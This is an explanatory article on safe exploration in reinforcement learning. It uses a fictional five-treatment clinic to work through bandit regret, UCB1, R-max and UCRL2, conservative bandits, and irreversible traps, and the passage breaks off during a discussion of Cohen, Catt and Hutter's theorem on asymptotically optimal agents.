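# Safe exploration in learning systems: the risks of optimism under uncertainty and the methods of conservative exploration

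## What is exploration, and what does it mean to explore safely?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error while limiting the harm the errors cause. It comes up wherever someone has to act to find out what the actions do, as when a doctor chooses among treatments, a shop sets prices, or an engineer lets a robot teach itself to walk. Researchers study it mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The field has good rules for exploring quickly, but the best studied, optimism under uncertainty, favours actions that could still turn out well and ignores how badly they might turn out. García and Fernández wrote in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that most exploration methods "are blind to the risk of actions".

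### Why a learner has to try what looks worse

Exploration means trying an option to learn about it even though another option currently looks better, whereas exploitation means choosing the option that currently looks best. A learner needs to explore only because it gets limited feedback on its options. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates this with two examples. An investor who buys one stock each morning can see in the evening how every stock did that day, so there is never a reason to buy a doubtful stock just to learn about it. A news website that shows each visitor one headline learns only whether the visitor clicked on that headline, so if it always shows headline 1, it can't learn whether headline 2 is better.

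A learner that tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far can get stuck on a worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two options. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its first trial. The learner then never tries it again and loses an average of 1/4 per round forever. If the learner could see both rewards in every round, the same rule would work well, because later results would soon outweigh the unlucky first one.

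So someone has to receive the option that looks worse. This hardly matters when that person is a website visitor. But Slivkins notes that the original application was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which should yield useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the patients.

### A clinic with five treatments

The example in the following sections takes its numbers from experiments in *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016). The paper simulated a default option with an average reward of 0.5 and four alternatives with averages of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Its own story is about a fictional company that wants to improve its website and cannot afford to lose more than a tenth of its revenue at any time.

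Suppose the options are treatments. A clinic knows from long records that its standard treatment, number 0, cures half of the patients who receive it. It could also use treatment 1, which cures 60%, or treatments 2, 3 and 4, which cure 40% each, but it does not know these four rates. Patients arrive one at a time, each gets one treatment, and the doctors see whether it worked. The example is only an illustration, and its rates were not measured on patients.

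The clinic faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options in which the learner sees only the chosen option's reward. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, so each option is called an arm. In each round t, the learner picks an arm Iₜ from {0, 1, …, K}, where K = 4 here. The reward Xₜ is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Each arm i has a fixed average reward μᵢ, and here μ₀ = 0.5 and μ₁ = 0.6.

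Regret is the total reward lost, compared with always choosing the best option. If Tᵢ(n) counts how often the learner has used arm i in n rounds, and Δᵢ is the gap between the best average and that of arm i, then

Rₙ = Σᵢ Tᵢ(n) · Δᵢ.

The gap is 0.1 for the standard treatment and 0.2 for each of the three poor ones. A clinic that never experiments therefore loses an average of 100 cures per 1,000 patients indefinitely. If it instead gives each of the five treatments to 200 patients, its regret over the same 1,000 is 140 cures, 40 more than if it had not experimented. Each later patient who gets treatment 1 gains an average of 0.1 cures over the standard, so the clinic needs another 400 patients to make up the difference. A learner counts as successful in this literature when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

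The clinic records what it has learned about each option as confidence bounds, a low estimate Lᵢ and a high estimate Uᵢ. The option's true average μᵢ lies between them, Lᵢ ≤ μᵢ ≤ Uᵢ, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds are usually the observed average plus and minus a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the margin takes four times as many patients. For the standard treatment, both bounds are 0.5 from the start.

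The margins behind formal guarantees can be wide. For a trial with 1,000 patients, five treatments and δ = 0.05, the formula that Foster and Rakhlin use gives a margin of about 0.44 on either side of the estimate for a treatment that 200 patients have received. A textbook 95% interval for that treatment alone would have a margin of about 0.07. The difference arises partly because the formula relies on a loose worst-case inequality, and partly because the bounds must hold simultaneously for every treatment after every patient.

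A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. "Treatment 1 for everyone" is a policy, and so is "treatment 1 unless the patient is pregnant". A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of sequential choice in which each action affects the next state as well as the reward. It consists of states S, actions A, rewards R and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The clinic's problem becomes an MDP when today's treatment changes the condition in which the same patient returns next week. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. The learner's actions don't change the arms, so a bad trial produces one bad result and leaves later choices unaffected.

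### Three things people mean by "safe"

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward in problems where it matters that the system performs reasonably well "and/or" keeps within safety limits, while it is still learning "and/or" once it is in use. Each "and/or" leaves room for quite different projects, and papers that use the same word often pursue different ones. (In still other work, the survey notes, risk means that results vary by chance even under the best policy. That problem exists without any exploration, since a gambler who knows all the odds has it too.)

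In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu and colleagues define a learner as safe if its total reward stays, at every moment, above a fixed share of what a baseline would have earned. The baseline is an existing option or policy known to be acceptable. With a tolerance of 10%, the clinic must average at least 0.45 cures per patient. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) applies a stricter rule to whole policies, counting a policy as safe only if it does at least as well as the baseline policy. Both papers count a disaster only as a low reward, so enough good results elsewhere can make up for it.

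Other authors keep harm separate from reward, and call a learner safe if no action breaks a limit. The simplest form is a yes-or-no rule. *Guardian* (2025) uses a function g(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is permissible in state s and 0 if it is not, and the learner may choose only among the permissible actions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead attach a cost to each action and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit. This limit is looser than a yes-or-no rule because it permits some costly actions, provided they are few or unlikely enough. In either case, keeping harm separate from reward prevents a system from offsetting harmful behaviour with a high reward, as Wendl and colleagues point out.

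Safety can also mean that nothing irreversible happens. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration methods assume an ergodic environment, where every state can be reached from every other, so the learner can eventually recover from any mistake. But a crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own, and a skier who descends into a valley without a lift is stuck there. They require, roughly, that whenever someone calls off the experiment, the learner can still return to where it started with at least a chosen probability.

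A learner can meet any of these requirements and fail another. Suppose the clinic tolerates a 10% shortfall in cures but forbids any treatment that causes serious bleeding in more than one patient in a hundred. It gives the standard treatment to 900 patients and treatment 2 to 100. It should then see 450 + 40 = 490 cures, which is 2% fewer than the 500 expected from the standard treatment alone and well within the tolerance. But if treatment 2 causes serious bleeding in one patient in twenty, about five patients will bleed and the clinic will have broken its limit, which it could not detect from the number of cures.

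The reverse happens if the clinic uses its 1,000 patients to compare treatments 2, 3 and 4 and all three are harmless. It then cures 400 people instead of 500, twice the shortfall it allows. Real algorithms have this problem too. Wendl and colleagues describe an earlier method, ActSafe, that guarantees safety but explores without regard to reward, so it may perform poorly while it explores.

A learner can meet both of the other requirements and still cause irreversible harm. Suppose treatment 1 is an antibiotic. Every course is harmless to the patient who takes it, cures go up, and the clinic meets its baseline and its limit every month. Meanwhile the courses breed resistance, until neither treatment 1 nor the standard treatment works any more. The averages have then changed, so the bandit model no longer fits and the clinic needs an MDP. No single prescription was the mistake, and a list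 of forbidden actions would not have prevented the harm. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies, not of individual states or actions. They construct a small MDP in which the same action, taken in the same state, belongs both to a safe policy and to a policy that is certain to end in a state with no exit. The two policies differ in what the learner does next and how often.

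Temporary harm can still break a safety limit. If a drug pushes a patient's blood pressure over the permitted value for an hour, the limit has been broken even if the patient is fine by evening. Some work therefore requires a system both to stay within limits and to be able to recover. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover exploring an unknown map makes only moves known to satisfy the safety constraint, and it must also keep a route back.

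### Safe at the end, or safe all along

All three requirements can apply to the learned policy, to the behaviour during learning, or to both. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally focused on the final policy and overlooked its quality during learning. This is sensible when the learning takes place in a simulator, where a crash wastes only some computing time, but much less so when the trials involve patients.

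The five-way trial shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the clinic tests the treatments in blocks of 200 patients and happens to begin with the three poor ones. After 600 patients it has cured about 240, where the standard would have cured 300, so it is 20% behind. It then tests the standard treatment and treatment 1, and after 1,000 patients the total is 460 against 500, which is 8% behind. The data now almost certainly single out treatment 1, and the clinic adopts it for good. The final policy is better than the standard and the total over the trial is within the 10% tolerance, but the clinic was far outside that tolerance for much of the trial. If it had tested treatment 1 first, the standard second and the poor treatments last, it would have stayed within the tolerance throughout, on average, but it had no way of knowing which order was better.

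Foster and Rakhlin recommend regret for medical examples because it reflects the quality of all the treatments given during learning, whereas the main alternative scores only the policy that the learner outputs after exploring. But because regret is a sum, it comes to 140 cures whichever order the clinic chooses, so it doesn't distinguish a trial that dipped 20% below the standard from one that stayed within bounds. For this reason, Wu and colleagues impose their constraint in every round, in addition to aiming for low regret. As far as they knew in 2016, nobody in reinforcement learning had maintained such a constraint on reward during learning, as opposed to using it to restrict which policies were admissible.

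Later papers often state the two demands separately. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) requires the learner to satisfy one safety constraint in each episode of exploration and then to deliver a final policy that satisfies a possibly different one. Wendl and colleagues write that poor performance during learning is tolerable but that safety must hold in every episode. The company in *Conservative Bandits* could not accept poor performance during learning, because that is the harm it fears. The two papers don't contradict each other, since Wendl and colleagues measure harm as a separate cost, while *Conservative Bandits* measures it through the reward.

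Safety during learning is also harder to provide, for a reason given in *DOPE* (2021), a paper on exploration in MDPs with safety constraints. Every policy the learner uses must be safe, but which policies are safe depends on how the environment responds to actions, which the learner does not yet know. Without some further assumption, it cannot choose even its first policy safely. *DOPE* therefore assumes that the learner starts with one policy known to be safe. The 2022 paper on reward-free learning makes the same assumption and suggests obtaining such a policy by imitating expert demonstrations. The clinic has its standard treatment, but from the cure rate in its records it knows only that the treatment is an acceptable baseline for cures. It would have to know separately whether the treatment also respects the limit on bleeding or breeds resistance.

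## Why does optimism work, and how does it cause harm?

Optimism under uncertainty means choosing the option with the highest upper confidence bound. The learner acts as if each option were as good as the data allow. This provably keeps regret low without advance knowledge of the options. But it also leads the learner to prefer an untried treatment to one with a long record, even if the untried treatment could harm the patient.

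### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, studied how to choose repeatedly among several options, such as medical treatments, to maximize the expected total reward. Their method computes an upper confidence index for each option and picks the option with the highest index. The index was hard to compute because it depended on the whole sequence of past rewards. In 1995, Agrawal found simpler indices that need only the total reward from each option. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted Agrawal's index into a rule called UCB1 and proved an upper bound on its regret after any number of rounds, whereas the earlier results held only in the long run.

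UCB1 plays every arm once. After that, in each round t, it plays the arm with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / Tᵢ).

Here x̄ᵢ is the average reward from arm i so far, Tᵢ is the number of times the learner has used that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner uses the arm and grows slowly while the learner uses other arms.

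Suppose the clinic has treated 500 patients. Treatment 1 has cured 58 of 100, and treatment 2 has cured 4 of 10. The bonus is 0.35 for treatment 1 and 1.11 for treatment 2, so their indices are 0.93 and 1.51. UCB1 ranks treatment 2 above treatment 1, although treatment 2 has the worse record and its index exceeds 1, the highest possible cure rate.

If an optimistically chosen treatment really is about as good as its upper bound, the patient has received a good treatment. Otherwise, the result tends to pull the treatment's average down towards its true rate, and the extra observation reduces the uncertainty, which shrinks the bonus. The treatment then loses the high index that got it chosen. The bonus also grows while a treatment goes unused, so UCB1 eventually retries the better treatment instead of abandoning it after one unlucky trial.

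### How often a bad arm gets played

Auer and colleagues turn this argument into a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose UCB1 gives a patient a treatment i whose true cure rate is lower than the best by a gap Δᵢ. Its index must then have been at least as high as that of the best treatment, which can happen only if at least one of these is true:

- the best treatment has been unlucky, and its observed average is below its true average by at least its bonus;
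- treatment i has been lucky, and its observed average is above its true average by at least its bonus;
- the bonus of treatment i is still more than half the gap, so that 2√(2 ln t / Tᵢ) > Δᵢ.

For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality shows that the probability of an average of s observations being off by c or more in a given direction is at most e^(−2sc²). When c is the UCB1 bonus, this bound is t⁻⁴, or one in 100 million when t = 100. The proof adds these probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of earlier uses to show that luck accounts for only a handful of plays.

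Nearly all the mistakes therefore happen while the bonus is still too large. Rearranging the third condition shows that it cannot hold once the learner has used the arm 8 ln n / Δᵢ² times. The expected number of plays of a bad arm in n rounds is then at most

8 ln n / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3.

For n = 10,000 patients and a gap of 0.2, the first term is about 1,842 and the rest is about 4, so UCB1 gives each of treatments 2, 3 and 4 to at most about 1,846 patients on average. With 100,000 patients the limit rises by only 461, which is why the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero. The limit is much more sensitive to the gap, and halving the gap roughly quadruples it. For the standard treatment, which is 0.1 worse than the best, the limit is about 7,370 with 10,000 patients.

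These four numbers are upper bounds, not forecasts, and add up to more than 10,000 patients. A better estimate uses the fact that UCB1 keeps the five indices roughly level, since it always plays the treatment with the highest index and thereby lowers that index. If the observed cure rates equalled the true ones, level indices after 10,000 patients would mean about 300 uses of each poor treatment, 850 of the standard and 8,250 of treatment 1. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) gives a long-run law for normally distributed rewards with variance 1, which works out at 2 ln n / Δ² plays, or about 460 for each poor treatment. This is somewhat higher than 300 because the law ignores the bonus that the best treatment still has.

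A clinic cannot reliably find the best treatment, whatever the cure rates are, without giving some patients a worse one. Lai and Robbins proved that a learner whose regret stays low on every problem of a given kind must keep returning to each inferior arm, and must do so more often when that arm is harder to tell from the best one. For cure rates of 0.4 and 0.6, their formula implies that about 114 of 10,000 patients must receive the worse treatment.

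If the estimate of 300 uses is right, UCB1 loses about 266 cures over 10,000 patients compared with always using treatment 1, while a clinic that never experiments and keeps using the standard treatment loses 1,000. The guarantee is much weaker than this estimate. It limits the regret to about 1,845 cures over 10,000 patients, and it doesn't ensure less regret than the standard treatment until the clinic has seen about 20,000.

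### Optimism when actions have consequences

In a Markov decision process, the learner also has to find out where its actions lead. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave the first formal justification of optimism for this setting. The algorithm starts with a deliberately false model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives Rmax forever. The learner computes the best policy for this model and follows it. When it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that state-action pair as known, replaces the imaginary transition with the observed transition frequencies, and computes a new policy.

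The proof follows the same reasoning as for bandits. If the policy keeps to known parts of the model, its predicted reward is about right. No real policy can do much better, because the false model overrates everything unknown, so the learner is already almost optimal. If the policy reaches an unknown pair instead, the learner gains information. Brafman and Tennenholtz write that the policy is "always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning". Since there are finitely many pairs, the learner comes close to the best achievable reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem. That number can still be enormous. With ten states, a ten-step horizon, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, the proof requires 64 billion tries before a pair counts as known.

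R-MAX treats each state-action pair as either known or unknown. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, which is closer to UCB1 because its optimism fades gradually. UCRL2 puts confidence bounds around every estimated reward and transition probability, which together define a set of plausible MDPs. It picks the MDP in which the best policy would earn the most, and follows that policy. It recomputes the policy when the number of times it has used some action in some state has doubled since the last update.

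In the clinic, this learner would assume that an untested drug works and that, by next week's visit, it will have left the patient in the best condition consistent with the data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter, the average time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest. It appears in the formula because an exploring learner may wander into what Jaksch and colleagues call a "bad part" of the MDP and need up to D steps to get out. If there is no way out, D is infinite and the guarantee is empty, a case that the next section takes up.

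### The first patients pay

Losses are greatest at the start, when uncertainty is greatest. On the level-index estimate, UCB1 gives a poor treatment to about 48 of the first 100 patients and 308 of the first 1,000, but to only about 29 of the last 1,000 in a run of 10,000. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the manager of a fictional company worries that bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) notes that an algorithm may be sure to learn a good policy eventually but offer no guarantee about the policies it uses along the way, "especially at the very beginning".

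How much harm this does depends on how bad the worse options are. In the clinic as described, the harm is slight. By the same estimate, the expected number of cures is never more than two or three below what the standard treatment would achieve, and it catches up after about 400 patients. But if treatments 2, 3 and 4 cured 10% of patients instead of 40%, the clinic would be about 15% behind after 100 patients, beyond its tolerance of 10%. UCB1 would give these worse treatments to fewer people, about 30 of the first 100, but it can learn how bad they are only by using them.

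Optimism can count against a treatment whose cure rate is well known. If the clinic relies on its records and sets both confidence bounds of the standard treatment to 0.5, that treatment gets no bonus, while each of the other four starts with an index well above 0.5. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients, so its index will almost certainly always stay above 0.5, and a clinic that follows plain optimism will almost never choose the standard treatment again. Every early patient gets an unproven treatment, even though the clinic could safely fall back on the standard one.

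### What the sum leaves out

Regret is a sum, so it also does not reflect who bears the losses. This is reasonable for a business that collects all the revenue itself, because next month's gains make up for this month's losses. But a patient who visits a clinic once with an acute illness does not benefit when later patients are cured.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, therefore apply a limit at every step. In their clinical example, each patient's expected response must be close to or better than that of the best treatment known so far. They call it "clearly unethical" to prescribe a treatment that may worsen a patient's health, and good total results across patients don't justify doing so. Strictly applied, their rule would forbid most of UCB1's choices in its first hundred rounds. It still doesn't protect every patient, because it limits only the expected response,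 and a treatment with an acceptable average can badly harm a few people.

Guarantees such as the one for UCRL2 hold with a stated probability, but the bound for UCB1 concerns expected regret. This is an average over all the ways a run could go, and a clinic gets only one run. Fan and Glynn studied how regret varies from run to run for algorithms tuned to achieve the lowest possible expected regret. They found that the probability of regret greater than x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. Such large regret typically occurs when the best arm does badly in its first few trials and the learner seldom uses it afterwards. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, had already warned that such algorithms "seem less attractive" once one considers the risk of regret far above the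 average.

More exploration makes these bad runs rarer. In Fan and Glynn's analysis, doubling exploration changes the rate from about 1/x to about 1/x². UCB1 explores more than the tuned algorithms when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it should have fewer bad runs. Caution can therefore require exploration, because a learner that stops experimenting too soon protects its next few patients but may leave all the later ones with an inferior treatment.

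### Rare disasters hardly move an average

UCB1 compares treatments by their average reward, and a rare event barely changes an average. Suppose treatment 2 causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 500, and the clinic records a death as 0, like any other failure. These reactions lower the treatment's average reward by at most 0.002. The bonus would shrink to that size only after about eight million uses of the treatment, so in practice UCB1 cannot detect the difference.

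The deaths themselves arrive much sooner. If UCB1 gives treatment 2 to 1,842 patients, as the bound permits, the probability of at least one fatal reaction is

1 − (499/500)^1842 ≈ 0.975,

and the expected number is 3.7. With the more realistic figure of 300 patients, the probability is still about 45%.

The harm is greater if the dangerous treatment is also the most effective one. On the same estimate, treatment 1 goes to about 8,250 of the 10,000 patients, and a risk of one in 500 would kill 16 or 17 of them. These deaths add nothing to the regret, because the patients received the option with the highest average. But treatment 1 also cures about 825 more of the 8,250 patients than the standard treatment would have. Some doctors might accept that trade-off for a lethal disease and nobody would for a rash, but UCB1 behaves the same way in both cases.

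Some versions of the rule do take account of how much results vary, but they use the information in the opposite way from a cautious doctor. The best known is UCB-V, by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*. A common form, which *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (2026) gives, has the index

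x̄ᵢ + √(2 σ̂ᵢ² ln t / Tᵢ) + 3B ln t / Tᵢ,

where σ̂ᵢ² is the observed variance of the rewards from arm i and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The last term allows for errors in the variance estimate itself. The purpose is to stop wasting trials on arms whose results are steady, since a few observations are enough to pin down a steady average.

UCB-V therefore gives erratic arms a larger bonus. Suppose two treatments are scored from 0 to 1 for how fully the patient recovers, and by round 1,000 each has been used 100 times with an average score of 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 for one treatment and 0.5 for the other, the bonuses are 0.24 and 0.39, so UCB-V picks the erratic treatment. This is sensible if only the average matters, because the erratic treatment's true average is more likely to be far above its observed one. A patient who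 fears a bad outcome would choose the steady treatment. Rules that penalize variability are covered later, with the financial applications.

### Would a large penalty fix this?

The objection that the clinic chose the wrong reward is partly right. If deaths matter more than other failures, the clinic should score a death as, say, −100, and this penalty would correct the learner's eventual choice of treatment. Suppose again that treatment 1 is the dangerous one. The penalty lowers its average reward from 0.6 to about 0.4, below that of the standard treatment, so a learner given the averages would avoid it. Without the penalty, UCB1 would go on using treatment 1 forever.

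But the learner doesn't know the averages. Until the first death, the results of treatment 1 look like those of a harmless drug that cures 60% of patients, so the penalty cannot affect the learner's estimate. The chance that 346 patients are treated without a death is about one half. Even after a death, one among several hundred patients is weak evidence about the death rate. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that an algorithm without prior knowledge cannot conclude that an action is good "unless it tries the other actions" and compares the results. This applies even when one of the other actions can be fatal.

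The penalty also makes an optimistic learner explore more. The proof for UCB1 requires rewards between 0 and 1. When they run from −100 to 1, the clinic must divide them by 101 or, equivalently, multiply the bonus by 101. The limit on the number of plays grows with the square of this factor, so for a gap of 0.1 it rises from about 7,370 to 75 million. With only 10,000 patients, the bonuses outweigh every difference between the treatments, and the learner gives each one to about 2,000 people. If treatment 1 is the dangerous one, this reduces the expected deaths from 16 or 17 to about 4. But if the dangerous treatment is one of the poor ones, the penalty raises its use from about 300 patients to about 2,000, and the expected deaths from 0.6 to 4. The guarantee for UCRL2 weakens similarly because its regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of rewards, as Jaksch and colleagues note.

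The penalty has an even stranger effect on UCB-V, where a death can raise a treatment's index. Suppose that after 2,500 patients the clinic has given each treatment to 500, and that the last patient on treatment 1 is the first to die on it. The reward of −100 lowers the treatment's observed average by 0.2, but it also raises the observed variance from 0.24 to about 20, which adds about 0.7 to the bonus. The index therefore rises by about 0.5, making UCB-V more likely to choose the treatment again. The death makes the clinic less sure of the average, so the confidence interval widens in both directions. An optimistic rule uses only the upper end of that interval.

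Penalties do work well when the harm is frequent and mild enough to learn from. They also work well when a common warning sign precedes the rare disaster and the designer knows to penalise the sign. A designer who knows which treatment can kill can also give it a low score from the start, or leave it out. In the last two cases, though, the designer's prior knowledge prevents the deaths, and the penalty only encodes that knowledge.

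### Thompson sampling and random exploration

Other exploration methods share most of optimism's problems. Thompson sampling, for example, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward. In every round it draws one value at random from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with a poor but short record has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another trial. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the method settles on the best arm.

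Thompson sampling doesn't systematically favour the least known arm, but it chooses an arm that looks worse than another only because of uncertainty. If the clinic knows that the standard treatment cures half its patients and considers every cure rate equally likely for the other four, the first patient gets the standard treatment only if all four draws fall below 0.5, which has a probability of 1 in 16. A clinic that doubts new drugs can explore more slowly by starting with distributions that put most of their weight on low cure rates. But the method still ranks treatments by average reward and sets no limit on the harm from any one trial. Khezeli and Bitar warn that optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling may both violate their step-by-step safety limit, and Fan and Glynn found the same rare, very large losses in both.

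In ε-greedy, the simplest kind of random exploration, the learner picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best record. This spreads the risk more evenly over time. If ε is one tenth and the standard treatment has the best record at the start, nine out of ten early patients receive it. But each treatment keeps getting 2% of all patients at random, even long after the data have shown it to be poor. A treatment that kills one patient in 500 would be given at random to about 200 of every 10,000 patients, with about a 33% chance of at least one death among those 200.

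Auer and colleagues showed that the regret of ε-greedy grows logarithmically, like that of UCB1, if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The learner must know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best. In their simulations, which ran for 100,000 rounds on seven sets of arms, a well-tuned version of this rule almost always did best. It did less well when there were many inferior arms of differing quality, because it explores them all equally, and the performance of a badly tuned version deteriorated quickly. Random exploration is therefore competitive on regret. Its one real safety advantage is that ε limits how many people are part of an experiment at any time, but like UCB1, it doesn't account for what can happen to them.

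### Where optimism is harmless

For many problems, these objections hardly matter. A news site that shows a dull headline loses one click, and the same site benefits from what it learns. The worst possible result of a trial is close to the average result of a bad option, so the average describes the harm well enough. The objections also hardly matter for learning in a simulator, as long as only the final policy is used outside it. When losses are mild and the run is long enough, UCB1 or one of its refinements is a good choice, and safety constraints would mostly slow it down.

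The number of rounds and the learner's reserves also matter, because an optimistic learner takes its losses early and recovers them later. The company that Wu and colleagues describe would probably come out ahead under UCB1 within its five-year plan, but it might not survive a bad first month.

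## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

A trap is a state from which the learner cannot return to good outcomes. A patient whose kidneys fail because of a drug is in a trap, and so is a company that goes bankrupt in its first month. The optimistic learners for MDPs have no protection against traps, because they treat every untried action as promising. Exploring more slowly only postpones the problem. If any untried action might be fatal, the learner needs another source of information about what is safe.

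### How regret theory avoids traps

Most regret guarantees for MDPs rule out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter textbook definition, which requires this under every fixed policy. The regret bound for UCRL2 needs only the weaker condition, which keeps the diameter D finite.

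Baumann and colleagues illustrate the danger with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, and on average one such trip in a hundred ends with the robot's destruction. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so a learner that compares single trips chooses the direct one. But the robot has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 direct trips. When the totals account for the deliveries a destroyed robot can no longer make, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on.

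Unlike the robot's designers, a learner may not know which actions are dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. The learner can't neglect either action, since it might lead to Heaven, but can't test it safely.

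Theorists have avoided this problem in several ways. Some, like Jaksch and colleagues, assume that the learner can recover from every error. Others return the learner to the start after each episode. This is realistic in a simulator, but in a clinic, starting again with a new patient does not restore the kidneys of the last one. Still others judge the learner only by how well it does from its current state, so a learner that has made an irreversible mistake counts as successful if it then does as well as it still can.

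### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel allow for traps and restrict the learner's policies instead. Their learner starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. An exploration policy is safe if there is a single return policy whose probability of getting a recalled learner home, averaged over this belief, is at least the chosen safety level. Among the safe policies, the learner picks the one that is expected to explore the most, using a bonus for unknown territory like the one in R-MAX.

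They also show why two simpler definitions fail. One requires only that a way back exists. Suppose a rover knows that one of two paths leads home and the other into a crater, but not which. A way back exists, but the rover has only an even chance of finding it. The other uses average transition probabilities. Suppose the rover goes through a door that is equally likely to always open from the inside or never open from the inside. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get out, but its real chance is one half however often it tries.

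*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a limit on planners that use only a model's average predictions. The proof constructs two environments with identical average predictions, only one of which contains an irreversible outcome. The planner has to act the same way in both, so it either risks getting stuck in the dangerous one or takes a needless detour in the harmless one.

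Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for every uncertain transition. Any policy that meets this condition is safe by the original definition, but some safe policies don't meet it. In one small example, the condition overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two.

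Their main experiment simulated a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre patch of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but could not climb anything steeper than 5 degrees. Without the safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater. With a safety level of 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain in 15,000 steps as it did without the constraint, and with a level of 0.70 about eleven times as much. The constraint helped exploration here because a stuck rover learns almost nothing. When they applied the 0.98 constraint to the average model without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

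The rover could measure slopes from a distance before driving down them, and Moldovan and Abbeel consider this kind of advance information critical for safety. A clinic usually can't get such information about an untried drug. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* later gave similar guarantees to theirs with less computation, for environments where each action has a fixed result, but it also needs some states known to be safe at the start. A safety level of 0.98 still permits a 2% chance of never getting back, which matters a great deal if the learner keeps taking such chances.

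### Why exploring forever is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even a modest-looking goal can force an agent to keep taking risks. Their agent acts in an environment without resets, where the result of an action may depend on everything that happened before. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, in which distant rewards count for less.

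The theorem's first premise is that the agent is asymptotically optimal. With probability 1, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its own policy π must shrink to zero:

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0,

where hₜ is the history up to time t. The agent must achieve this in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Both values start from the agent's present position, so an agent in a trap meets the condition if nothing else it could do there would be better. This makes the goal much weaker than low regret, which requires the agent to do about as well as was possible from the beginning.

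The second premise, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever.

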